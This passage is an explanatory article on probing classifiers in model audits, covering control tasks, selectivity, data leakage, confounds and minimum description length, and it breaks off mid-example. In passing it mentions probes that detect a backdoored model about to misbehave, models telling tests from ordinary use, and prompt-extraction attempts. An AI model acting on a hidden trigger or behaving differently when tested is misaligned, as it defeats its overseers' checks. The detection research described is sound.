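# Control tasks and selectivity for expressive probes in model audits

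## What a probe shows and the two errors an audit can make

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. These numbers are the network's activations for that input, also called its representation of the input. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, every layer produces one such list for each token (a word or a piece of a word), often with several thousand numbers. No programmer decided what any of these numbers should stand for. A probe is a classifier that takes activations and predicts a property that a researcher has chosen, such as whether a word is a verb, whether a statement is true or whether a request is harmful. Training the probe does not change the network.

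According to Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers trained some of the first classifiers of this kind on word vectors in 2015. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) used simple probes to follow a network layer by layer. Probes now also have practical uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares several probe designs with classifiers built from whole language models, and in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list auditing a model for sensitive information as an appropriate use of probing. Here, an audit is an investigation that ends in a report on whether a model represents some property.

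### Building a probe

The auditor gathers thousands of inputs, labels each one for the property of interest, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer. Most of the examples, often 80%, serve as training data, which an algorithm uses to adjust the probe's weights so that its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The rest are held-out data, which are not used in training, and the probe's accuracy is the share of them it labels correctly. Belinkov points out that this accuracy depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model, so treating it as a fact about the model requires further argument.

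Probes also differ in the functions they can represent. Write h for the activations, a list of d numbers. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds a constant:

score = b + Σ wᵢhᵢ

A positive score means yes. Each activation moves the score by a fixed amount per unit, whatever the values of the others. A quadratic probe adds a weight for every product of two activations:

score = b + Σ wᵢhᵢ + Σ qᵢⱼhᵢhⱼ

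A quadratic probe also uses products of pairs of activations, so it can respond to combinations, such as two activations having the same sign, that no weighted sum of activations can express. With 4,096 activations there are about 8.4 million distinct products, and giving each its own weight would make the probe very large. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses fewer weights by building the quadratic part from a limited set of squared weighted sums. Its polynomial probes were up to 10% more accurate than linear ones on some models and some categories of harmful prompt.

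A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small neural network. It computes a set of weighted sums of the activations, called hidden units, replaces the negative ones with zero (in the most common version), and applies a linear classifier to the result. With enough hidden units, it can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of activations.

A probe family is the set of all probes of one form, and its expressivity is the range of functions it can represent. The quadratic family contains the linear one, because a quadratic probe is linear when all its product weights are zero. An MLP with two or more hidden units can also reproduce any linear probe.

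### Two ways for an audit to be wrong

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use. A false detection occurs if the auditor reports that the model represents the distinction when the evidence is due to the probe, the data or chance. For example, if every test prompt in the dataset was a multiple-choice question, the probe may have learned to recognise multiple choice. A missed encoding occurs if the auditor reports that the distinction is absent when the model represents it in a form the probes could not read.

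A low score never rules out that the model encodes the information in a form the probe missed. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Bürger and colleagues trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones. The probes predicted best from the middle layers of small models such as Llama-3-8B. In later layers the information was either gone or no longer linearly separable, and an auditor cannot determine which from a linear probe alone.

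The natural response is to try a wider family of probes. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports a case in which this raised the score. The probes predicted whether a reasoning model would succeed at a task. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 and an MLP reached 0.76, where AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The MLP may have scored higher because the activations encode the property nonlinearly, in a form that no linear probe reads well. It may also have computed which tasks were hard, rather than reading this from the activations.

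This ambiguity is inherent in widening the probe family, because a larger family's best probe fits at least as well as the best probe of any smaller family it contains. This holds for every property, including those the model doesn't use. An auditor who reports every property that passes 90% accuracy will therefore miss fewer encodings with a wider family, but will also report more properties that the model never computed.

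In practice, a more expressive probe does not always perform better, because its performance also depends on training. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes that larger probes need more data. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, an MLP did worse than a linear classifier on sparse word-count vectors. So when an MLP probe fails to find a property, that does not rule out that the model encodes it either.

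### When activations preserve the input

If no two inputs produce the same activations, then the activations determine the input and therefore any property that depends only on the input, such as whether a sentence contains an even number of vowels. A function from activations to the property must therefore exist. Hewitt and Liang (2019) conclude in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that an expressive enough probe can learn any task from a lossless encoding if it has enough training data. High accuracy from such a probe would then not be evidence that the model had computed the property.

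Language models appear to meet the condition. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that in a standard decoder-only transformer, the usual design for a language model, different prompts lead to different activations at the last token with probability one over the random starting weights. The proof assumes smooth components, a finite vocabulary and a limited prompt length, and it allows exceptions, such as two tokens with identical embeddings or a model whose numbers have been coarsely rounded. The researchers found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. The theorem applies both before and after training, so even an untrained model preserves its input.

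This shows that the function exists, but not that a particular probe will find it. Two prompts can have different activations that lie very close together, and a probe might need more examples than anyone has to separate them. The related problem of recovering the text itself from activations has a unique answer, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) attributes the difficulty to computing it.

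Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, report a case where an ordinary MLP probe finds information that a linear probe mostly misses. They studied PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts time series. It cuts a series into patches of 16 consecutive values, then embeds each patch as 128 numbers by multiplying it by a matrix and adding a position vector. One of their probing tasks, volatility, was to predict a patch's variance quartile, so chance accuracy was 25%. On one dataset, a linear probe on the embedding scored 38.9% and an MLP with 128 hidden units scored 99.0%.

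Variance requires squaring, and at that point the model had only multiplied by fixed weights and added, so the MLP probe must have done the nonlinear step itself. After the model's first full layer, which contains nonlinear steps, the linear probe reached about 84%, while the MLP probe's score hardly moved. An auditor using only the MLP probe would have found volatility everywhere and could not have seen where the model began to compute it.

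### Linear probes can memorise

A linear probe cannot square a number, but it can fit arbitrary labels on a small number of points. If three points in the plane do not lie on one line, a straight line can separate the points labelled yes from those labelled no, however the labels are assigned. This fails for four points. For example, no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. In d dimensions, a linear classifier can fit every labelling of d + 1 points in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), but not every labelling of d + 2 points.

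In the proof, each label is +1 or −1, and the probe's score must equal the label exactly. Each example then gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the constant. For up to d + 1 points in general position, these equations are independent, so they have a solution whatever the labels are.

Fitting a linear probe to 2,000 examples from a model with 4,096 activations per token means solving 2,000 equations in 4,097 unknowns. An auditor could toss a coin for each label and still obtain a probe with 100% accuracy on its training data. More data removes this freedom only gradually. By Cover's theorem (1965), a linear classifier of this size can still fit exactly half of all possible labellings of 8,194 points in general position. A quadratic probe also takes products of activations as inputs, which raises the number of examples it can fit, whatever their labels, from 4,097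 to about 8.4 million. Real activations cluster more than random points do, so these figures indicate only the rough scale.

Some studies train probes with fewer examples than activations. The main probe in *Before the Choice* (2026), which looked for traces of a language model's upcoming choices, had 2,625 training examples and 5,376 activations. Too little data can also make a probe miss a property. On one of that study's controls, the probe's score rose from 0.394 to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 examples to 852.

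### What held-out data fix

Testing a probe on held-out data shows whether it has only memorised noise. If every label was assigned at random, fitting the training examples perfectly doesn't help the probe predict the labels of new ones. *The Model's Tell* (2026) includes this check for probes that detect attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. When the probes were retrained on shuffled labels, they scored between 0.500 and 0.521 AUROC on held-out data for the three models tested.

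A random-label control that every probe fails equally reveals little about how expressive a probe is. Kim and Kim make this point about their own control, which stays at chance by construction. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks avoid this problem by giving each word a fixed random label, so a probe can apply the labels it memorises to held-out sentences containing the same words.

Testing on held-out data also doesn't reveal whether the probe itself is computing the property. The 99.0% for volatility was a held-out score, and an MLP that has learned to compute variance computes it correctly on new patches too.

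Held-out examples sometimes share information with the training examples, and this leakage can raise a probe's score. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports on MLP probes that predict whether a model's answers about scientists are correct. For a Llama model, the AUROC was 0.904 when individual questions were split at random and 0.765 when all questions about one person stayed on the same side of the split, although another difference between the two protocols may explain part of the gap. Leakage can also lower a score. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), the examples came in near-identical pairs with opposite labels. Splitting the pairs between training and test data gave 24.4% accuracy at one layer, well below chance, and keeping them together gave 56%.

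Even a clean split does not remove confounds, which are other properties that coincide with the target in the training data. The probe may learn a confound instead of the target, or learn both. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses a small example to show why accuracy cannot detect this. Let T be 1 for a surgeon's biography and 0 for a nurse's, and let N be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. The scores T and T + 0.5N both rank every surgeon above every nurse, so both have a perfect AUROC, but the second also tracks gender. Klein then measured the effect in real probes, using training data in which 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women. Among 65 linear probes of statistically equivalent accuracy on one model, editing only the gender in a biography shifted the score by 9% to 42% of the distance between the two occupations, depending on the probe.

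Data from a different source can expose such a probe when more data from the same source would not. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested a probe for harmful requests that scored 98.8% on data like its training set but 7.5% on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests.

Using a held-out set to choose a probe can also make the probe's score on that set too high. If an auditor tries thirty layers and four probe families and reports the best held-out score, that score partly reflects chance, and the auditor needs another set of examples to evaluate the chosen probe.

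### Decodable, easy to decode, used

Audit reports tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that the property can be decoded, meaning that some probe recovers it from the activations of new inputs. If activations preserve the input, every property of the input can in principle be decoded. Decodability can still be enough for monitoring, because the operator needs correct warnings but not an explanation of the mechanism. Barez and colleagues cite linear probes that detected, with an AUROC above 99%, when a model with a hidden trigger was about to misbehave.

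A stronger claim is that the model made the property easy to decode. A layer cannot add information about the input, but it can rearrange what is already there. PatchTST's first layer did this when it raised the linear probe's score for volatility from 39% to 84%. Evidence for this claim always requires a comparison with the raw input, an earlier layer, an untrained network or a control task, and "easy" always means easy for a particular probe family. *Probes and Validity*, a set of online notes, uses "selective" for a narrower version of the claim, in which the probe does better on the real task than on a matched control.

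A probe score alone cannot support the claim that the model uses the property, because that claim is about behaviour. Supporting it requires an intervention, which means changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke the activations behind a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into separate features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's own true-or-false answers flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Barez and colleagues caution against concluding that the model ignores the property when an intervention has no effect, since the network may carry the same information along another path.

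## Part-of-speech tags in ELMo: control tasks and selectivity

A probe can score well on a property of words by memorising the label each word had in the training data. To find out how much of a probe's accuracy this could explain, Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on a second task that can be solved only by memorising each word's label. They did this on ELMo, a 2018 language model, with part-of-speech tags (noun, verb, adjective and so on) as the property.

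ELMo first builds a vector for each word from its letters alone. Two layers of LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time, then add information from the rest of the sentence. Each layer outputs 1,024 numbers per word. The probes trained on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text in which annotators marked every word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. Most of the experiments used the first LSTM layer, which earlier work had found most useful for similar tasks.

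### Building the control task

Linguists distinguish word types from word tokens. The word "run" is one type, and each occurrence of it in a text is a token. Hewitt and Liang built the control task in three steps:

1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. For each type, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with the probability of each tag equal to its share of the tokens in the real data.
3. Give every token the tag drawn for its type, in every sentence, in the training data and the held-out data alike.

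Suppose the draw gives "run" the tag for adjectives. Then "run" counts as an adjective both in "a long run", where the real tag is noun, and in "they run", where it is verb. Drawing from the real tag distribution keeps the common tags roughly as common as before, although Hewitt and Liang note that the exact distribution is not crucial. They then trained one probe on the real tags and another of the same form on the random ones, and subtracted the held-out accuracies:

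selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

ELMo was trained before the random tags were drawn, so its activations cannot contain them. The probe has to learn each word's tag separately from its own training data, because one word's tag gives no information about another's. It can then apply those tags to new sentences, because words recur. The best possible control accuracy is therefore the share of held-out tokens whose word types also occur in the training data, plus chance successes on the rest. A few hundred common words make up a large part of English text, so a probe that memorises only those does well.

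If ELMo produced the same 1,024 activations for every occurrence of a word, even a linear probe could memorise arbitrary tags for roughly a thousand words.

### Results for the tags

The default MLPs had 1,000 units in each hidden layer. The dropout rows show the same probes trained with 40% dropout, which sets a random 40% of the numbers to zero at each training step. The last setting of each probe is a smaller version that Hewitt and Liang chose using selectivity. The "rank 10" linear probe computes all 45 tag scores from ten weighted sums of the activations.

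| Probe | Setting | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | Dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | Default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | Dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | Default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
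| MLP, two hidden layers | Dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The default one-hidden-layer MLP probe beats the default linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random tags. Its advantage on the real task is therefore poor evidence that ELMo stores some of the tag information nonlinearly.

A selectivity of 26.0 does not mean that 26 points of the accuracy are due to ELMo, because the probe trained on real tags is separate from the one trained on random tags and may have memorised much less. Low selectivity therefore leaves open whether the MLP extracted tags that ELMo already encodes or memorised a tag for each word. High selectivity narrows the possibilities. If a linear probe reached 97.2% purely by memorising each word's tag, the real tags must have been far easier to memorise than random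 ones, and that would itself reflect how ELMo arranges words.

Shrinking the MLP to ten hidden units lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 points on the random ones. Ten units are evidently enough to predict the real tags but not to memorize thousands of arbitrary pairings of words and tags. Hewitt and Liang conclude that MLP probes with hundreds of hidden units, which were common at the time, were larger than they needed to be. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for tags, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a word list. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised selectivity only at some strengths, with no obvious way to tell in advance which ones.

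Dropout was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it raised the tagging MLPs' control accuracy and lowered their selectivity. People use dropout to narrow the gap between training and held-out accuracy. A memorised word list leaves little gap to narrow because it also works on new sentences.

The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The MLP was better than the linear probe at telling adjectives from nouns inside phrases, but worse at singular proper nouns. It often tagged the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP combined separate signals for plurals and proper nouns. If so, the more expressive probe was making its own distinction from signals in ELMo's representations.

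### Results for sentence structure

The second task was to find each word's grammatical parent. In "the dog barked", the parent of "the" is "dog" and the parent of "dog" is "barked". A control label cannot be a fixed position, because sentences vary in length, so Hewitt and Liang randomly gave each word type one of three rules, which were to choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. They replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their activations.

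| Probe | Setting | Real parents (%) | Random rules (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | Default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear | Dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Bilinear | Weight decay | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | Default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | Dropout | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | Weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
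| MLP, two hidden layers | Default | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | Dropout | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 50 hidden units | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

(The paper's discussion quotes 16.7 and 1.3 as the default selectivities of the bilinear probe and the two-layer MLP. In its table these are the dropout results, and the default figures are 6.6 and 1.9.)

The most selective probe here is not the most accurate one. With default settings, the two-layer MLP beats the bilinear probe by 4.9 points on the real task, and it stays ahead when both probes use settings chosen for selectivity. Hewitt and Liang infer that ELMo contains some information about sentence structure that a bilinear function cannot extract. They accept that a researcher might choose an MLP for this reason and then tune it for selectivity. An auditor who always chose the most selective probe would risk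 missing information that the model encodes.

The one-layer MLP's negative selectivity means only that the three arbitrary rules were easier for it than English grammar. The tag control has 45 possible labels and the parent control has three possible rules, so selectivity scores cannot be compared between the two tasks.

### Comparing ELMo's two layers

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag slightly better from ELMo's first LSTM layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang got the same ordering with a linear probe, 97.2% accuracy against 96.6%. But selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. A probe can probably identify words more easily from the first layer because it is closer to the word vectors, and this may explain the extra 0.6 points. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog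 post that accompanied their paper, says the result fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it, and "merely reopens the question".

They also replaced ELMo's LSTM layers with untrained ones but kept its trained word vectors. An MLP probe reached 97.1% on the untrained network and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, so by accuracy alone the second layer's training seems to have added nothing. Selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on the second layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the second layer cannot rely on word identity and must be using something that ELMo learned. That inference seems too strong for the MLP, which still got about 88% of the random tags right on that layer. The pattern also fails when the bilinear probe predicts grammatical parents, a case they don't discuss. There, the probe was slightly less selective on the second layer (6.2) than on the first (6.7).

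A later method asks more directly what a layer adds to word identity. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on the word vectors B and another on B joined to the layer's activations H, and compare how badly each predicts the labels:

information added by H = loss(B) − loss(B and H)

The loss is cross-entropy, which penalises a probe for giving the correct label a low probability. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) explains the advantage over probing each layer separately. A layer probed separately scores lower if it has discarded word identity, even when it has added information from context. Giving the second probe the word vectors as well restores the discarded information, so the comparison measures only what the layer adds. With this method, Hewitt and colleagues found parts of speech accessible at deeper layers than earlier comparisons had suggested,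 which supports the suspicion about ELMo.

### Why shuffled labels are not a substitute

Many studies instead shuffle the labels among individual examples, as *The Model's Tell* did. Two occurrences of "run" may then carry different labels, so what a probe memorises is no help on held-out data. Suppose label j makes up a share pⱼ of the held-out data and the probe predicts it for a share qⱼ of the examples. If the labels have no connection with the activations, then

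expected accuracy = Σ qⱼpⱼ ≤ the largest pⱼ

No probe, however expressive, can expect to beat always guessing the most common label.

*Knowing Before Answering* (2026), a study of models that answer from retrieved documents, uses probes to sort the activations of 13 language models into three classes. Accuracy with real labels ranged from 69% to 91%. With shuffled labels, it stayed between 32.6% and 34.1% for every model, from 90 million to 32 billion parameters. The shuffled control is a useful check on the experiment itself, since a score well above a third would have pointed to an error such as test examples in the training data. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes its own shuffled control only as a check on the association between labels and activations.

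The confusion can come from how a control task is defined. Barez and colleagues describe it as one that "assigns random labels to inputs", which omits the requirement that the labels follow something that recurs. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, gave each multiple-choice question one fixed random answer out of four. But it split the data into five parts with each question in only one, so a probe never saw a test question during training and could not use what it had memorised. The expected control accuracy was therefore 25% for any probe, and the reported selectivity of more than 25 points measures only how far accuracy on the real task exceeded chance. It does not support the study's conclusion that the result does not come from the probe family.

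Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, extend the recurring structure of control tasks to targets that depend on several tokens. They followed linear probes through the training of two Pythia language models. For tags and similar targets, they gave each word type one random label. For numerical targets that depend on two or three consecutive tokens, such as a token's probability given the previous two, they drew one random value for each pair or triple. Triples recur much less often than single words, so a probe can reuse less of what it memorised, and the control is closer to a plain shuffle.

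A researcher can also prevent word lookup by keeping test words out of the training data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) did this for probes that predict how often a letter occurs in a word. At most layers, the probes were more than 80% accurate on words and tokens absent from their training data. Memorising words cannot explain this accuracy, though the probes may have learned to count letters themselves.

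### The objection that the model helps with the control

Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, object that control accuracy would then have to be the same whatever activations the probe reads. They tested this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with its trained weights and with randomly reset weights. They used a linear classifier, an MLP and prompting. In prompting, GPT-2 itself produced the tag, after training had adjusted 200 vectors placed in front of the sentence.

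| Method | Trained GPT-2: real tags (%) | Trained GPT-2: random tags (%) | Random GPT-2: real tags (%) | Random GPT-2: random tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods when the weights were random, so it depends on the model as well as on the probe. Li and colleagues also think selectivity ranked the methods wrongly. Prompting had the lowest selectivity on the trained model, but on the random model its accuracy on the real tags was only half a point higher than always guessing the most common one, which suggests that prompting itself contributes the least to accuracy.

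Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. In the ELMo results, the same linear probe learned about 71% of the random tags from the first layer and 65% from the second. To learn a random tag, a probe needs activations that let it tell words apart and enough capacity to attach a tag to each word. Assigning tags at random guarantees only that the probe learns which tag goes with which word, rather than finding that pairing in the activations.

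This is less of a problem for selectivity than it may seem. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* defines selectivity for a probe family on a given representation, which is the relevant quantity for an audit. When activations make words easy to identify, a probe trained on the real task can also look words up more easily, so a control meant to measure that opportunity should vary with the activations. When two probes read the same activations, any difference in control accuracy has to come from the probes and their training, as with the 92.8% and 71.2% on ELMo's first layer. Li and colleagues' three methods used different activations. The linear probe read GPT-2's last layer, the MLP read a learned mixture of all layers, and prompting changed the activations by adding vectors to the input. Their ranking therefore reflects differences in the activations as well as differences between the probes.

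The objection does count against using selectivity to compare how well different models or layers represent a property. A model may store both word identity and parts of speech very clearly, and its probes would still have low selectivity.

Another criterion, information gain, keeps the real labels and compares the activations with a version from which a "control function" has removed the context. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the two criteria have very similar errors when both use cross-entropy instead of accuracy. In its experiments on English, French and Spanish tags, the rank correlation between accuracy-based selectivity and cross-entropy-based information gain was only 0.09 to 0.16. The correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion was similarly low, at 0.06 to 0.18, so the choice of score may matter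 as much as the choice of control.

### Controls for position

Control tasks with random word tags detect only one shortcut: memorizing the tag for each word. They would not have caught the MLP probe that computed variance in PatchTST, because that probe did not need to memorize particular inputs and so would have had high selectivity. Auditors therefore have to design a control around the shortcut they suspect.

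In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) suspected that their probes might be relying on token position. They had two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks, and saved the hidden state at every token of the reasoning. They then inserted each state into a run in which the model had to answer at once, and labelled the state "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" if it wasn't. Linear probes predicted these labels on new questions with an average AUROC of 0.836 for LLaMA and 0.796 for Qwen. However, earlier tokens in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by estimating how far along a token is.

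The first of two controls, the origin control, gives all states at the same position one fixed random label, just as Hewitt and Liang gave one to each word type. The same positions occur in every question, so a probe that can read position can learn these labels and apply them to new questions. The second, the within-position control, keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the states at each position. Each position therefore keeps its true success rate, and a control probe can improve its predictions only by learning those rates.

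| Model | Real AUROC | Origin control | Selectivity | Within-position control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The within-position control tests the suspicion more directly, because it keeps the suspected shortcut and removes everything else. A probe using position alone scores only slightly above 0.5. Selectivity against this control was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, though it was only 0.042 for Qwen on a causal judgement task. Because the shuffle also breaks the link between a label and its question, some of this selectivity could come from probes that detect easy questions without distinguishing helpful from unhelpful states within one chain of reasoning.

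*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) used a related control for small models that track a running state, such as the number of open brackets at each point in a sequence. Jiang moved each sequence's whole list of labels to a different sequence, so a probe could learn only which bracket depths are common at which positions. That probe got about 24% right, exactly what position alone predicts, while probes trained on the real labels reached 100%, so position does not explain the real score. The reassigned lists do not recur with their sequences, so the control could not have shown how much the probe could memorise.

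### Changing what the instructions mean

Jin and Rinard (2023) faced a harder problem in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, because a probe might compute the property by a general rule. They trained a language model on 500,000 short random programs that steer a robot around a grid with five instructions: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each program followed five examples of the grid before and after the program ran. The training text never included the grid partway through a program. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs the model wrote for new examples were correct.

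As the model wrote a program, probes predicted three facts from its activations: which way the robot would be facing at that point, how far it would be from its start, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The score was the geometric mean of the three accuracies. A linear probe scored 63.2, an MLP with one hidden layer scored 79.1, and an MLP with two hidden layers scored 82.3.

These scores could mean that the model tracked the robot, or that its activations held only a record of the starting grids and the instructions so far, and the probe learned to carry out those instructions. As Jin and Rinard point out, assigning a random label to each program state cannot distinguish between these explanations. Random labels destroy the way instructions combine, so no probe could learn to execute the program from the record.

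The researchers kept the programs and the activations but changed what the instructions mean. In the "flip" version, turn left and turn right swap meanings. In the "adversarial" version, all five instructions get new meanings. For example, turn right now means move, and move means turn left. The researchers ran the original programs under the new meanings to find where the robot would have been, then trained new probes to predict this from the original activations. If the activations hold only a record of the instructions, a probe should learn the new meanings about as easily as the old ones. If the model has tracked the robot under the original meanings, the new probes should do worse.

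| Probe | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse under the new meanings, and Jin and Rinard reject the explanation that the model keeps only a record. The control also revealed that high probe scores early in training, when the model generated few distinct programs, were misleading. The probes scored equally high under the flipped meanings, so they had evidently learned to interpret those few programs themselves.

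The larger drops in the adversarial column are hard to interpret because the adversarial meanings may make the robot's direction harder to compute, even from a perfect record. Four of the five instructions turn the robot under those meanings, compared with two under the original ones, so its direction changes more often. The flipped language mirrors the original and should be about equally hard, so its smaller drops are clearer evidence. They may also understate the effect, because a probe that can read the robot's true path can often get the flipped path by reflecting it.

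The two-layer MLP lost the least, 1.7 points under the flip and 6.2 under the adversarial meanings. It could recover most of a history that there was no reason for the model to represent. Much of its score of 82.3 could therefore come from the MLP interpreting the program itself, though the drop indicates that the model also contributed something.

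## The same tags measured in bits: minimum description length

Measuring selectivity requires a second, invented task, and in Hewitt and Liang's experiments selectivity varied widely with the size of the probe. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) kept ELMo and the part-of-speech tags but replaced accuracy with codelength, the number of bits needed to send the tags to someone who already has the activations. This number includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so a probe that reaches 97% accuracy by memorising thousands of words should have a longer codelength than one that does so with a simple rule.

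The underlying principle is minimum description length (MDL), which Rissanen introduced in 1978. Under MDL, the best model is the one that gives the shortest total code for the data, including the bits needed to describe the model itself.

### Sending labels with a probe

In the minimum description length setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations x₁, …, xₙ. Only the sender has the labels y₁, …, yₙ, each of which takes one of K values. Without a probe, the sender uses log₂ K bits for each label, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no label and about 5.5 bits for one of 45 tags. This is the uniform code, and it takes n log₂ K bits in total.

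If both people have the same probe, and the probe gives every possible label a probability, they can agree on short codewords for likely labels and long ones for unlikely labels. A label with probability p then costs −log₂ p bits. That is 0.15 bits for a label the probe thought 90% likely, and 6.6 bits for one it thought 1% likely. Over the whole dataset, to within one bit:

data codelength = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

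This is the cross-entropy loss that probe training already minimises, summed over the labels and expressed in bits.

The receiver cannot train the sender's probe without the labels, so the sender must transmit the probe too. Sending each weight as an ordinary 32-bit number takes far too many bits. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, calculate that a network with a million weights would take 32 million bits, about 200 times the length of the uniform code for the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Voita and Titov used two codes that need fewer bits.

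### The variational code

The sender and receiver first agree on a prior α, a probability distribution over the probe's weights. Training then produces a second distribution β over the weights instead of one exact value for each. The total cost is

variational codelength = KL(β ‖ α) + E[−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)], with θ drawn from β

The second term is the average data codelength. The first, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the price of the probe. It is zero if β equals α, and it grows as training moves the weights away from the prior or fixes them more precisely. For a single weight whose prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and whose trained distribution is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, it is

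KL = [(s² + m² − 1)/2 − ln s] / ln 2 bits

Moving the mean to 3 without narrowing the distribution adds 6.5 bits to the description length, and narrowing the standard deviation to 0.01 while keeping the mean at 0 adds 5.9 bits. A weight that barely affects the predictions can keep its wide distribution, so it adds almost nothing. Voita and Titov chose a prior that encourages training to switch off whole units, so they could also see how large the remaining probe was.

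### The online code

In the online (or prequential) code, the sender never transmits the probe's weights. The sender and receiver agree on the probe's form, random seed and training procedure, and divide the data into blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂, …, n.

1. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels with the uniform code.
2. Both people train the probe on all the labels sent so far. They follow the same procedure from the same seed, so they obtain the same weights.
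3. The sender uses this probe to encode the next block.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has every label.

If θᵢ stands for the weights learned from the first tᵢ examples, and there are S blocks, then

online codelength = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels in block i + 1 | their activations, θᵢ), for i = 1 to S − 1

Learning the probe adds bits in the early blocks, where it has seen too few labels to predict well. In practice, an auditor trains a probe on growing portions of the data and adds up its losses on the portions that follow, without transmitting anything. Voita and Titov trained on 0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, and roughly doubled the portion each time up to 50%.

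Suppose an audit has 1,000 words, each labelled as a verb or not, and a control task in which a coin toss decides each word type's label. The following figures are invented for illustration.

| Block | Real task: bits per label | Real task: total | Control: bits per label | Control: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Next 100 | 0.60 | 60 | 1.02 | 102 |
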